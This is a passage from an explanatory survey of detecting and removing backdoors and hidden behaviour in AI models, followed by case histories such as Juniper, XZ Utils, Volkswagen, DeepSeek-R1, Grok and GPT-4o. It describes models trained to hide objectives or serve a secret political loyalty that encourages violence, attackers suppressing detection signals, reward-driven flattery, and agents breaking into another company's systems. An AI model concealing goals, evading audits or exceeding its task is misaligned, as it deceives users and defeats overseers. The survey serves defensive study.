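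A follow-up study, in which the researchers already knew the model's hidden objective, tested more ways of questioning the model. They had trained the assistant to conceal this objective, but had not trained it to write the user's side of the conversation. In one such conversation, the simulated user asked about the fictional Oxford study that had supposedly catalogued the mistakes. This method worked only occasionally, and getting the model to narrate what the assistant was doing worked much better.

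### Audits for a secret loyalty

Auditors had far less success in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026). A model with a secret loyalty covertly serves a particular person or organisation, called the principal. The principal in this experiment was a politician. When a user expressed extreme views, and acting on them would benefit the politician, the model encouraged the user to do so, even through violence. Otherwise it behaved like an ordinary assistant.

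The researchers made versions with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. Each version showed the loyalty in about 70% of test conversations meant to activate it, at most 2.5% of conversations without the activating condition, and at most 1% of conversations about a different politician.

Lamerton and Roger varied how much the auditors knew. Some knew only that a model can have a hidden objective, and others that the objective might be a secret loyalty. Of the remaining groups, one also knew the condition that activates the loyalty, one knew the principal instead, and one knew both.

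The auditors had black-box access and used five techniques, collecting 30 answers per model with each. They detected nothing in any model when they did not know the principal, even if they knew the activating condition. The table shows the share of answers that revealed the loyalty when the auditors knew the principal but not the condition.

| Technique | 1.5 billion weights | 7 billion | 32 billion |
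|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | 10% | 17% | 10% |
| Model writes both sides of the conversation | 10% | 0% | 7% |
| Model continues a raw text | 3% | 0% | 13% |
| Auditor writes the start of the answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Auditor writes the start of private notes | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The samples were small. Even if a technique revealed the loyalty 9.5% of the time, 30 independent answers would all miss it with probability

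(1 − 0.095)^30 ≈ 5%.

Across all five techniques, 150 misses would put the average rate below about 2%. The true limit is somewhat higher because each technique used only ten different prompts, three times each.

Petri, an AI agent that conducts whole conversations with a model to look for misconduct, did no better. Unless it was given both the principal and the condition, its ratings of the trained models were close to those of the original ones. With both facts, it brought out the loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the three trained models. But the smallest original model, which had not been trained to be loyal, gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations. Without a clean model for comparison, an auditor could easily conclude that a model had been trained to be loyal when it had not.

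Auditors who don't know the principal could try every plausible candidate. With 100 politicians, 100 possible conditions and 20 conversations for each combination, that would take

100 × 100 × 20 = 200,000 conversations.

Lamerton and Roger consider such a search impractical unless the auditors can narrow down the candidates first.

Access to the training data helped much more. The researchers mixed poisoned conversations with ordinary ones and had a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate 100 random examples from each mixture on a five-point scale of concern.

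| Poisoned share of the data | Examples with the highest rating | Of these, poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

A random sample of 100 would contain about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned examples respectively, so the monitor gave its highest rating to between a third and a half of them. That is enough to be useful, because one correct alarm can start an investigation. However, these examples openly encouraged extreme acts, and the research on subliminal learning showed that a trait can also pass through data that looks harmless. In November 2026, *GhostBusters*, by Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, presented a method that identified a trait planted in a test dataset without being given a description of it.

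### Probes and steering

Auditors with white-box access can examine a model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute as it processes a text. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*, published in 2024, did this with the company's own sleeper agents. A linear probe measures how far the activations point in a particular direction. To find a suitable direction, the researchers used generic questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" and compared the model's activations for the answers "yes" and "no". In the simplest form of the method, if h₊ and h₋ are the average activations for the two answers, the direction and the score of a new prompt x are

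w = h₊ − h₋

s(x) = w · h(x).

A high probe score predicts that the model is about to misbehave. Given a randomly chosen prompt that activates the backdoor and another that doesn't, the best probes scored the first higher more than 99% of the time. The researchers needed the model's weights to build these probes, but no information about the trigger or the payload.

The trigger still has to appear in the text that the probe examines. A probe can therefore monitor a model in use and might stop an answer before the user sees it, but it doesn't help an auditor find the trigger beforehand.

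In November 2026 Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt*, tested whether the same kind of direction could turn a backdoor off. They used steering, which adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model is running:

h′ = h + αw.

The experiments used 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion weights each. A direction built from the questions in Anthropic's study worked no better than random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user would not normally know the trigger. No single change disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without also breaking the models.

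These results are compatible with Anthropic's, because a direction can indicate a model's state without causing the model's behaviour. Suppose two numbers in the activations, a and b, are both 0 for ordinary prompts and both 1 when the trigger is present, and the payload depends only on b. A probe that reads a will always detect the trigger, but setting a to 0 will not prevent the payload. The steering result therefore does not undermine probes as detectors, but it is a good reason not to assume that a direction that reveals a backdoor also controls it.

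### Sparse autoencoders and single neurons

A probe tests for one state that the researcher has chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder separates the activations into many components, which an auditor can then examine without knowing what to look for. It approximates the activations h as a sum of fixed directions dᵢ in varying amounts fᵢ. Training typically minimises

|h − Σ fᵢdᵢ|² + λ Σ |fᵢ|.

The first term measures the approximation error, and the second penalizes the use of many components at once. Because only a few components are active for any text, people can often work out what each one represents by reading the texts that activate it most.

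In Anthropic's auditing game, this method linked the model's odd behaviour to the training documents about reward models. The auditors needed the model's weights, an autoencoder trained for the model and a sample of the training data. They used the sample to work out what the components meant.

Qin, Hua and colleagues used autoencoders for a different problem, in which the auditor knows the payload and wants to find the trigger. For example, an auditor who suspects that a model might sabotage its users would want to know when. The team considered only triggers with a meaning, such as the year being 2028, rather than arbitrary strings. They searched for a change in the activations that would produce the payload, then interpreted that change by comparing it with the autoencoder's components. They recovered the triggers of simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

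An autoencoder takes extra training, and its components are only an approximation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) instead compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with its counterpart in the original. They report that this helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in models with backdoors, emergent misalignment and traits acquired by subliminal learning. The comparison requires the original model, which a buyer of a fully proprietary model would not have.

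### Comparing a model with an imitation

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) look for hidden behaviour without knowing the trigger, the payload or the training data. They train a second model to imitate the suspect model on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts where the imitation fails.

The imitator starts as a public model that the auditor believes to be clean. Training minimises the squared difference between its activations and the suspect's, added up over the layers l and averaged over N ordinary prompts x, typically about 10,000:

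(1/N) Σₓ Σₗ |hₗ(x, imitator) − hₗ(x, suspect)|².

Ordinary prompts almost never contain a rare trigger, so the imitator learns the suspect's normal behaviour without the hidden part.

The imitation also tends to fail on prompts that resemble the trigger. As a toy example, suppose the suspect model doubles every number, but adds an extra 10 for 50 and an extra 1 for 49 and 51. An imitation trained on the numbers up to 40 learns only to double. An auditor who compares the two at 49 finds a difference of 1, which is a reason to investigate nearby numbers even without having tried 50.

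One of the test models quoted the villain Voldemort to users who expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Haselhorst and colleagues compared it with its imitator on 518 groups of ten prompts. The average difference was 0.00168, with a standard deviation of 0.000382. A group of prompts about Harry Potter that did not express any obsession scored about 0.0040, which is

(0.0040 − 0.00168) ÷ 0.000382 ≈ 6.1

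standard deviations above the average. Prompts expressing an obsession with a fictional series in general were 2.7 above it.

In all eight backdoored models, prompts containing the actual trigger stood out by about seven standard deviations or more. Since an auditor wouldn't have those prompts, a more realistic measure is how high the related groups rank among all 518. The eight models scored between 0.40 and 0.85 on this measure, where 1 is a perfect ranking, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for random rankings. A reconstruction of Anthropic's sleeper agent scored lowest, probably because its trigger is an arbitrary marker that few ordinary prompts resemble.

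The method may reveal that someone has tampered with a model even when it cannot locate the trigger. *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them* describes two models that complied with any harmful request followed by a secret string. The method did not find the string, but prompts about explosives and cyberattacks stood out by four to six standard deviations. This evidence is less clear because the imitator started from a model with separate safety training, and Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that two such models will differ in how they refuse requests even without tampering.

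The researchers also tested an attacker who knows the method and tries to suppress the difference. In six attempts with the Harry Potter backdoor, the share of triggers that worked fell from 100% to between 13% and 48%, and the Harry Potter group fell from first place to between 9th and 86th. The researchers conclude that an attacker cannot hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. This seems too strong for a test with one backdoor. In one attempt, the backdoor still worked almost half the time, which could do a lot of harm, and the Harry Potter group ranked 31st, where an auditor might not look.

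Each audit involves training a complete imitator and produces only a ranking. Some group will score highest whether or not the model has a backdoor, so a person still has to investigate the results.

### Recovering the trigger

Microsoft researchers have developed a method that tries to recover a backdoor's trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that ordinary malware scanners miss backdoors in a model's weights because they look for malicious code.

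The method, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), relies on the tendency of language models to memorise some of their training examples, including poisoned ones. It generates text from the suspect model in many different ways and searches the output for short strings that affect the model as a trigger would. In one test, the researchers used 510 ways of generating text on each of 12 small sleeper agents, which gave them

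510 × 12 = 6,120 texts

to search. The auditor needs the weights, but doesn't have to train anything or know the trigger or payload. The method works only if the backdoor came from training data and the model memorised some of it. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorisation in one of their own backdoored models, although their imitation method made those signs stronger.

Such results are hard to compare because each team chooses its own test models. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, tests several methods on the same collection of backdoors, including one designed to evade detection. Some methods detected that a model had been poisoned, but none reliably revealed the backdoor. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post about the same research, describes comparing the poisoned models with a control that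 had received clean fine-tuning. Without such a control, a method that only detects fine-tuning could appear to detect poisoning, and almost every model in use has been fine-tuned.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, also concludes that defences for language models lag behind attacks. It covers Chain-of-Scrutiny, a method that needs only black-box access. The method has the model write out its reasoning and checks whether the reasoning supports the answer, since a backdoor often leads directly from the trigger to the payload. Like a probe, this method can detect the backdoor only when the trigger is present.

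### What an alarm means

As the example with binaries showed, most alarms can be false when backdoors are rare. Zeng, Severi and colleagues, in *Lazare, veni foras*, give detection rates for language models whose neurons they had edited. Detectors built by AI agents flagged 91.4% of the altered models and 9.7% of the clean ones. If p is the share of models with a backdoor, the probability that an alarm is correct is

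0.914p ÷ (0.914p + 0.097(1 − p)).

| Share of models with a backdoor | Chance that an alarm is correct | Chance that a model without an alarm has a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 8.7% |
| 10% | 51% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 8.7% | 0.10% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.01% |

The top row corresponds to an experiment with equal numbers of clean and altered models. Nobody knows what share of the models that people download is altered, but if it is 1%, about ten out of eleven alarms are false. An alarm still raises the probability of a backdoor from 1% to 8.7%.

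A higher hit rate would do little to change this. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a detector that, for three particular triggers, found every backdoor but also wrongly flagged 5% of clean models. If 1% of models had backdoors, only about one in six of its alarms would be correct, because clean models would far outnumber backdoored ones.

A second test helps if it makes different mistakes. Suppose another detector had the same error rates as the one built by Zeng and colleagues' agents, but its errors were independent. If 1% of models contained a backdoor, a model flagged by both detectors would have a 47% chance of containing one. Two detectors that both look for unusual weights would probably make many of the same mistakes, so an auditor would do better to combine methods that use different evidence, such as the weights and the training data.

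### Removing a backdoor

The owner of a suspicious model may try to remove the backdoor rather than discard the model. The theorems on removing undetectable backdoors cover much simpler models, so the evidence on language models comes from experiments.

Removal is easiest when the defender knows the trigger. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) assumes that the defender has this knowledge and the weights, but not the original model or the training data. The aim is for the model to answer a prompt with the trigger as it would answer the same prompt without it. The method, weight orthogonalisation, prevents a layer from producing any output in a chosen direction. If d is a direction of length 1 and W is the layer's table of weights, the new table is

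W′ = W − ddᵀW.

For example, suppose the direction d is (0.6, 0.8) and the layer's output is (1, 2). The part of the output along d has length 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. Subtracting 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (−0.32, 0.24), which has no part along d. If the backdoor depends on d, this stops it from working, along with anything else that depends on d.

*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* describes a method for removing backdoors from models that fill in missing words throughout a text instead of writing from left to right. The method searches for the trigger, then uses it to retrain the model on its own answers to 512 ordinary prompts, without a clean model for comparison. Across twelve sets of tests, the attacks' average success rate fell from 95% to 1%.

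Many people download LoRA adapters, small files of changes that they add to a model they already trust. The trusted model gives defenders a clean comparison, which makes their task easier. *LoRA-Patch* (2026) uses this comparison to correct the directions in which a suspicious adapter changes the model. In tests with five attacks and three models, the correction suppressed the backdoors while preserving ordinary performance, and it took less than 20 seconds to prepare.

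*Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) removes a single direction from the adapter and measures the side effects in more detail. The cleaned model answered 115 of 300 multiple-choice questions correctly, one fewer than the trusted model without any adapter. It followed a required three-part format 91.7% of the time, up from 50.0% with the poisoned adapter. But the same procedure damaged an adapter that had no backdoor, because it cannot distinguish a direction that a backdoor uses from one that a legitimate task uses. The paper therefore recommends testing adapters first and cleaning only the suspicious ones. If 1% of adapters had a backdoor, then at the detection rates in the table, about 91% of the adapters chosen for cleaning would have no backdoor, and the procedure might damage them.

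The multiple-choice result is only partly reassuring, because Harabor and colleagues found that such tests can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers. Removal methods that change activations or weights may also cause damage that these tests miss.

If the trigger is unknown, a defender can exploit similarities between backdoors. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to refuse prompts containing that trigger. This substantially reduced the success of the unknown backdoor in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, with no substantial loss on a test of conversation quality. The paper suggests that backdoors for the same task may share internal mechanisms. The defender may therefore have to guess roughly what the unknown backdoor does.

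*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) studies how far this effect extends. Its models contained eight backdoors with different payloads, such as switching to French, writing in capitals or describing something positive. The researchers removed one backdoor at a time and found that this could weaken others.

Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, make several backdoored variants of the suspect model, look for a signature the variants share, and neutralise it in the suspect. They found that a model stores the association between trigger and payload redundantly, so disabling one copy may leave others working. They report success against at least five types of attack. *Plato's Form* (2026) similarly suppresses components that a suspect model shares with known backdoors. It criticises earlier methods for assuming that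 defenders have clean data for the model's intended task or know what the payload is.

These success rates have a serious practical limitation because the researchers used known triggers to confirm that backdoors had stopped working. A defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot run that test, and the backdoor may be suppressed rather than gone. Shone and Dunlap found a similar problem with methods meant to make models forget dangerous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of those they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

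### Do test models resemble real ones?

Haselhorst and colleagues warn that their own test models may be easier to detect than real ones. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion weights. The weakest results came from two Chinese models already in use, which they tested for political censorship. The scores there were 0.30 and 0.22, compared with 0.16 for a random ranking. Comparison with a base model also cannot show whether anyone installed the censorship deliberately.

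Auditors in an experiment also have an advantage. Anthropic's four teams knew something was wrong with the model and later received an example of the behaviour. An auditor checking a model before its release may have no such clue and no way to know when to stop looking.

Some tests may also be too hard. A company auditing its own model has the full training record and far more time than these auditors. The loyalty that Lamerton and Roger trained into their model was also unusually narrow. In the versions trained on diluted data, Petri activated it in at most 3 of 100 conversations, so it might seldom have affected real users either. Lamerton and Roger expect that an attacker with better data could make such a loyalty more reliable.

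If a behaviour that nobody planted appears on ordinary prompts, as emergent misalignment often does, the imitator in Haselhorst and colleagues' method will learn it too, and the difference between the imitator and the original model will disappear. Ordinary testing may still find the behaviour. The hardest case would be an unplanted tendency that appears only in rare situations. Nobody has a known example of this to test the methods on.

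Test models are probably easier to audit than a careful attacker's model, so failures on them are more informative than successes. A method that finds a planted backdoor in a model with 7 billion weights may not find one in a much larger model built by someone who knows the method. But when black-box auditors miss a loyalty that a small research team installed by fine-tuning, they have little reason to expect better results against a well-funded attacker. Data monitoring that succeeds in experiments may also fail against such an attacker, who would avoid training examples that openly praise violence.

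## Cases found in systems in use

Experimenters know what they have hidden in a test model. When hidden behaviour turns up in a product, investigators have to work out who put it there, who else knew and how long it had been active, and often they never find out.

### One character in the Linux kernel

In 2003 the developers of the Linux kernel kept their master copy of the source code in BitKeeper. BitMover, the company that made BitKeeper, also published a copy in an older system, CVS, for people who disliked BitKeeper. On 4 November someone added two lines of code directly to the CVS copy, in which a single equals sign granted administrator rights instead of checking for them.

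Freedom to Tinker's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* (2013) explains that the lines were in wait4, a function that programs use to wait for something to happen. They took effect only when a program called wait4 with a combination of options that the documentation forbade, which ordinary programs would not do. The lines appeared to return an error code for this forbidden call, but they never did, because their condition included an assignment with the value 0, which C treats as "false". Their only effect was to give the calling program full control of the machine.

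BitMover's head, Larry McVoy, listed the suspicious log entries in a message to the kernel's developers (McVoy's *BK2CVS problem*, 2003). They carried the name of David Miller, a trusted developer, who denied making them. One entry added the two lines. About 20 minutes later, another deleted 58 lines, and a third soon put 58 lines back, with a comment apologising for working on the wrong file. The intruder may have added the last two entries to make the episode look like a harmless mistake.

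The alteration lasted less than a day. McVoy's follow-up, *Re: BK2CVS problem* (2003), describes how BitMover produced the CVS copy on its own machine, sent it to the public server and compared the two every night by checksum, a short number calculated from a file's contents. The altered file failed the comparison, and its new log entries lacked the usual pointer to a matching change in BitKeeper.

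An automatic comparison caught the change, and McVoy restored the file before he knew what the lines did. He at first told the developers that it was "not a big deal". Two of them then looked at the code and thought it odd, and one suspected a backdoor. McVoy, an expert, admitted that he had missed the single equals sign even with the code in front of him.

The developers disagreed about how much harm the change could have done. McVoy thought that someone using the CVS copy might have unknowingly passed it on as part of a larger contribution. *Re: BK2CVS problem* (LKML, 2003), apparently written by Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel's development, replied that nothing could have reached a release this way, because the people who merged changes did not use CVS. In *LWN.net Weekly Edition for November 13, 2003*, Corbet (2003) agreed but thought that an email forged to look as if it came from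 a trusted contributor might have succeeded. Nobody has identified the intruder.

### A random-number standard with room for a key

Encryption keys have to be unpredictable. Most computers produce them with a generator that turns a small secret number, its state, into a long series of numbers that look random. Anyone who learns the state can calculate all the later numbers, and so the keys made from them.

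The US National Security Agency (NSA) designed a generator called Dual EC DRBG, which NIST published as a standard in 2006. It uses an elliptic curve, which for this purpose is a very large set of points with a rule for adding them. Multiplying a point by 5 means adding five copies of it together. The standard specifies two points, P and Q. If the state is s, and x( ) stands for the first coordinate of a point, then

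output = x(sQ)

next state = x(sP).

The generator drops two of the 32 bytes of each output. Now suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = dQ. Since

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP,

this person can take an output, try all 2^16 = 65,536 possibilities for the missing bytes, and multiply each resulting point by d. One of the results gives the next state, and a little more output shows which.

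Ordinary numbers can illustrate the step if we keep only the remainder after dividing by 101. Let Q be 5 and d be 7, so that P is 35. If the state is 9, the output is 9 × 5 = 45, and the next state is 9 × 35 = 315, which leaves a remainder of 12. Someone who knows d and sees only the output can calculate 7 × 45 = 315 and also get 12. Anyone could find d by division here, but nobody knows a feasible way to find it on the real curve, so the constants may have a secret key that inspecting them would not reveal.

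Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft cryptographers, pointed this out publicly in 2007. They showed that such a key could exist, but not that anyone had it. The standard remained in place for six more years, until September 2013, when the *New York Times* reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden that strongly implied the NSA had engineered the weakness. NIST then withdrew its recommendation.

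### The Juniper routers

Juniper Networks, a maker of network equipment, had meanwhile built Dual EC into ScreenOS, the operating system of devices that companies used to encrypt connections between sites. Juniper chose its own Q and said it used Dual EC only to feed a second generator, which would have kept attackers from seeing the raw output.

Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, reverse-engineered the software and found that the second generator never ran. The loop meant to run it would continue until a counter passed 31. But an earlier step, which fetched new starting values from Dual EC, used the same counter and left it at 32, so the code inside the loop was never executed. Several experienced researchers who suspected a bug in this routine had failed to see it, as had the laboratory that certified ScreenOS under a US government standard.

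The version of ScreenOS that introduced Dual EC, released in 2008, also lengthened the random number that a device sends openly at the start of a connection from 20 bytes to 32. With 20 bytes of a coordinate, an attacker would have to guess the other 12, which have

2^96 ≈ 7.9 × 10^28

possible values. The longer number exposed 30 bytes and left only the 65,536 possibilities. As far as Checkoway and colleagues could tell, Juniper's own engineers made these changes. Each could be an ordinary design decision or mistake, yet together they let anyone who knew the right d read customers' traffic. Juniper has not explained how it chose its Q, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone did.

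In 2012 someone gained access to Juniper's source code and replaced Q with a different point. The intruder also updated the expected answer of a built-in self-test, which would otherwise have failed. Juniper distributed the altered software for more than three years. In December 2015 it announced that an internal code review had found unauthorised code, but it did not say who was responsible or give further details.

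Testing the devices could not have exposed the change, because numbers generated with the new Q look exactly as random as the old ones. Checkoway and colleagues confirmed that the attack was practical by installing their own Q on a device they had bought, then decrypting a recorded connection using only that connection's traffic.

The intruder had to change very little because the 2008 version already contained the rest. Checkoway and colleagues take this as a warning to governments that want encryption with a special key for the police. Even if the authorities guard their key perfectly, an intruder who can edit the software may change it to work with a different key.

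### Volkswagen's test detector

Regulators test a car's emissions on rollers, following a published schedule of speeds so that anyone can repeat the test. The main US city test covers 17.77 km in 1,877 seconds. Because the schedule is fixed, software can easily detect the test, and Volkswagen used engine software that did so.

In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues (2017) analysed the engine control unit, which Bosch supplied. Its software contained an "acoustic condition" that compared the distance travelled with the time since the car first exceeded a set speed. For each known test, two curves gave the smallest and largest distance that a car in the test could have covered by any given moment. For example, if the curves for one test allow 4 to 5 km after ten minutes, a car that has covered 7 km by then cannot be taking that test. Once the car had gone outside the limits for every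 known test, the software relaxed some of the emission controls. Some cars then emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

The car thus ran cleanly until its software had ruled out a test, whereas most backdoors wait for a special signal before misbehaving. This design tolerates misclassifying an ordinary drive as a test, since the car then merely runs cleanly for a while. General Motors had used a cruder version in Cadillacs from 1991 to 1995. Testers kept the air conditioning off, so the engine ran with a dirtier fuel mixture when the air conditioning was on.

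Bosch wrote and documented the Volkswagen software, and Volkswagen set its constants, including the curves. Contag and colleagues found no evidence that carmakers wrote any of the code. One diagram of the acoustic condition is on page 3,102 of an 8,771-page Bosch document. People at both companies could therefore have read how the detector worked, but its name did not indicate its purpose, and the documents do not show how many people understood it.

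The curves first appear in documents from May 2007, which cover five tests. Later versions covered up to ten. In December 2014, when California's regulator was already investigating Volkswagen, four versions for the Passat gained another check, which ruled out certain tests if the driver turned the steering wheel by more than 20 degrees for over a second.

The investigation began when researchers at West Virginia University measured diesel cars on the road and reported in 2014 that two Volkswagens emitted far more pollution than they had in the laboratory. The US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company in September 2015, and Scientific American reported Volkswagen's admission that 11 million vehicles had the software.

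Once Contag and colleagues knew what to look for, they could automatically search firmware images, which are copies of the software installed in control units. Their tool searched for pairs of curves that the software read at the same moment and used as upper and lower limits. It took less than two minutes per image on average. Of 924 images, 406 contained the detector, and 333 of these had at least one active test profile. The tool would miss a detector that worked differently, such as one the team found by hand in the Fiat 500X, which used a timer because emissions tests are short.

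### A trusted maintainer of XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. In 2021 its maintainer was Lasse Collin, an unpaid volunteer. Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) records how someone using the name Jia Tan took over much of the work. Jia Tan sent a harmless first improvement in October 2021 and many useful ones afterwards. In 2022 people using other names, probably invented for the purpose, complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to hand over the project. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that the project was a hobby. By the end of that year Jia Tan could change the code directly.

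On 23 February 2024 Jia Tan added a hidden program to two files of test data. Compression projects need test files to check how their software handles damaged input. A note that predated Jia Tan said that many of these files had been made by hand and that no readable source existed, so reviewers had no source to inspect. The instructions that extracted the hidden program were in the packaged release but not in the public code repository. Release packages often contain extra build files, so another one did not look suspicious.

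*backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024) reports that the backdoor installed itself only when someone was building a package for certain kinds of Linux on a common type of processor. In the finished system, it became active only inside the program that handles remote logins, and it stayed inactive if it detected some debugging tools. Once it was active, the attacker could run any command without logging in. Later analysis showed that the commands had to be signed with the attacker's secret key, so no tester could have set off the payload by chance. Goldwasser and colleagues had proposed this kind of trigger for classifiers.

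Andres Freund, a software developer who says he is not a security researcher, noticed that remote logins on his system were using a lot of processor time. A failed login had taken 0.299 seconds with the clean library and took 0.807 with the new one, a difference of

0.807 − 0.299 = 0.508 seconds.

The backdoor spent this time searching the computer's memory for the function it needed to replace, and did so at each login, whether or not the attacker was involved. Freund had also seen errors from a tool that checks how programs use memory. Jia Tan knew about such errors and had released a new version to stop them, disguising the change as an unrelated repair.

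Freund worked out the cause on 28 March, 34 days after the hidden program entered the repository. By then the backdoored versions had spread mostly to pre-release systems. Reproducible builds would not have exposed the backdoor, but comparing the release with the repository would have revealed the extra instructions. Collin appears not to have known about the backdoor, and nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

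### Two hours on npm

An attacker can also steal a maintainer's identity instead of spending two years building one. In September 2025 an attacker used a fake security notice to get the login details of Josh Junon, who maintained popular packages on npm, the main public collection of JavaScript code. The attacker then published altered versions of 18 packages that together had more than two billion downloads a week. When the altered code ran in a web browser, it looked for cryptocurrency payments and replaced the recipient's address with whichever of the attacker's addresses looked most similar, so that a user who glanced at the payment would not notice the change.

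As with part of the XZ backdoor, the malicious lines were in the published packages but not in the public source code. Automatic monitoring by the security company Aikido raised an alarm soon after publication. One developer found the code independently when his build failed, because the code called a function that his older version of the JavaScript software did not have. Junon learned of the attack from others. The altered packages were available for only about two hours, and the attacker seems to have stolen very little.

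### Politics and insecure code in DeepSeek-R1

Somebody wrote the malicious lines in each of these programs, but investigators who find a harmful pattern in an AI model may still not know whether anybody intended it.

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes such a pattern in DeepSeek-R1, an open model that a Chinese company had released ten months earlier. The US security company gave the model 50 programming tasks and varied only the description of the customer, such as "for a financial institution" or "run by Uyghurs". These details had no bearing on the tasks. There were 121 descriptions, and the model attempted each combination five times, which makes

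50 × 121 × 5 = 30,250 answers.

With no description of the customer, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's programs had serious security flaws. Lawfare gives 16% for a Western open model in the same test. When the customer was an industrial control system based in Tibet, DeepSeek-R1's rate rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike's headline figure, an increase of "up to 50%", is relative. The increase here is 8.2 percentage points, or 43% of the original rate.

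Chance could account for a single result of this size. Each description produced 50 × 5 = 250 answers, so 27.2% corresponds to 68 flawed programs, against 47 or 48 at the ordinary rate. If both rates come from 250 independent answers, random variation would produce a gap at least this large in about 3% of comparisons, or three or four out of 120. But CrowdStrike reports several statistically significant differences, and the effect was especially marked for subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. Random gaps would be no more likely for those subjects than for others. The exact rates are uncertain because another language model judged the programs, and its judgements matched a human's on 91% of a sample of 85.

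The refusals are easier to interpret. DeepSeek-R1 declined to write code for the Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, in 45% of cases. Sometimes it worked out a detailed plan in its written reasoning, then replied that it could not help. CrowdStrike ran the model on its own, without the filters of DeepSeek's app, so the refusals came from the weights.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training for this purpose may have taught the model to associate certain groups with something bad. The less secure code would then be a side effect, similar to emergent misalignment. The size of the effect fits this explanation, since a saboteur would probably want more than eight extra flawed programs in every hundred. But a small effect is also easier to deny. The outputs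 alone cannot show whether the effect was intended, though DeepSeek's training data might.

### Grok's altered instructions

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began to answer unrelated questions on the social network X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says Unauthorized Modification Made Grok Spout White Genocide* quotes the company's explanation that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic.

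If this account is right, an insider had a hidden purpose and concealed it badly. Users saw the result within hours because it appeared in answers about unrelated subjects. A system prompt is also short and written in ordinary language, so a person with access can read it in minutes. The instruction could have gone unnoticed for much longer if it had applied only to questions about South Africa.

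The account comes only from xAI, which did not name the person who made the change. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, that person had bypassed the review process. xAI promised stricter checks, a team to monitor answers around the clock and publication of its system prompts. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when an instruction led Grok to briefly ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

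In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler in posts on X. This time xAI blamed an accident. It said a software update had brought back old instructions, which made Grok imitate the extremist posts it was replying to, and that the update had been active for 16 hours.

Publishing the system prompt helps people detect edits to it, but does not reveal tendencies the model acquired in training. The same month, users noticed that a new version, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question, although its prompt did not instruct it to. The programmer Simon Willison thought the behaviour was probably unintended, and that the model had inferred from Musk's ownership of xAI that it should consult his views.

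### Unplanted behaviour in OpenAI's models

OpenAI's flattering model is a clearer case of behaviour that nobody planted. On 25 April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users had. Users soon complained that it praised bad ideas and encouraged people's anger and doubts. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

In its account of the episode, OpenAI said it had combined several changes that each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and people tend to like agreement. The usual tests and a trial with a small group of users gave good results. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead with the release. This is a real example of a model learning to exploit mistakes in its reward, the danger that Marks and colleagues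 had built into their auditing game.

In 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to solve a set of test problems broke into another company's systems. Tunguz (2026) argues in *The OpenAI Hack & the Question of Intent* that three theories of AI behaviour explain the break-in equally well.

### How the cases came to light

| Case | What people noticed | Who noticed | Time until then |
|---|---|---|---|
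| Linux | Two copies of a file differed | The company that made the copies | Less than a day |
| Juniper's altered constant | Unauthorised code, during a review | Juniper | Over three years |
| Volkswagen | Higher emissions on the road than in the laboratory | University researchers | About seven years |
| XZ Utils | Slow logins | A developer working on something else | 34 days |
| npm packages | An automatic alert and a failed build | A security company and a developer | Within hours |
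| DeepSeek-R1 | Weaker code for certain customers | A security company | Ten months until publication |
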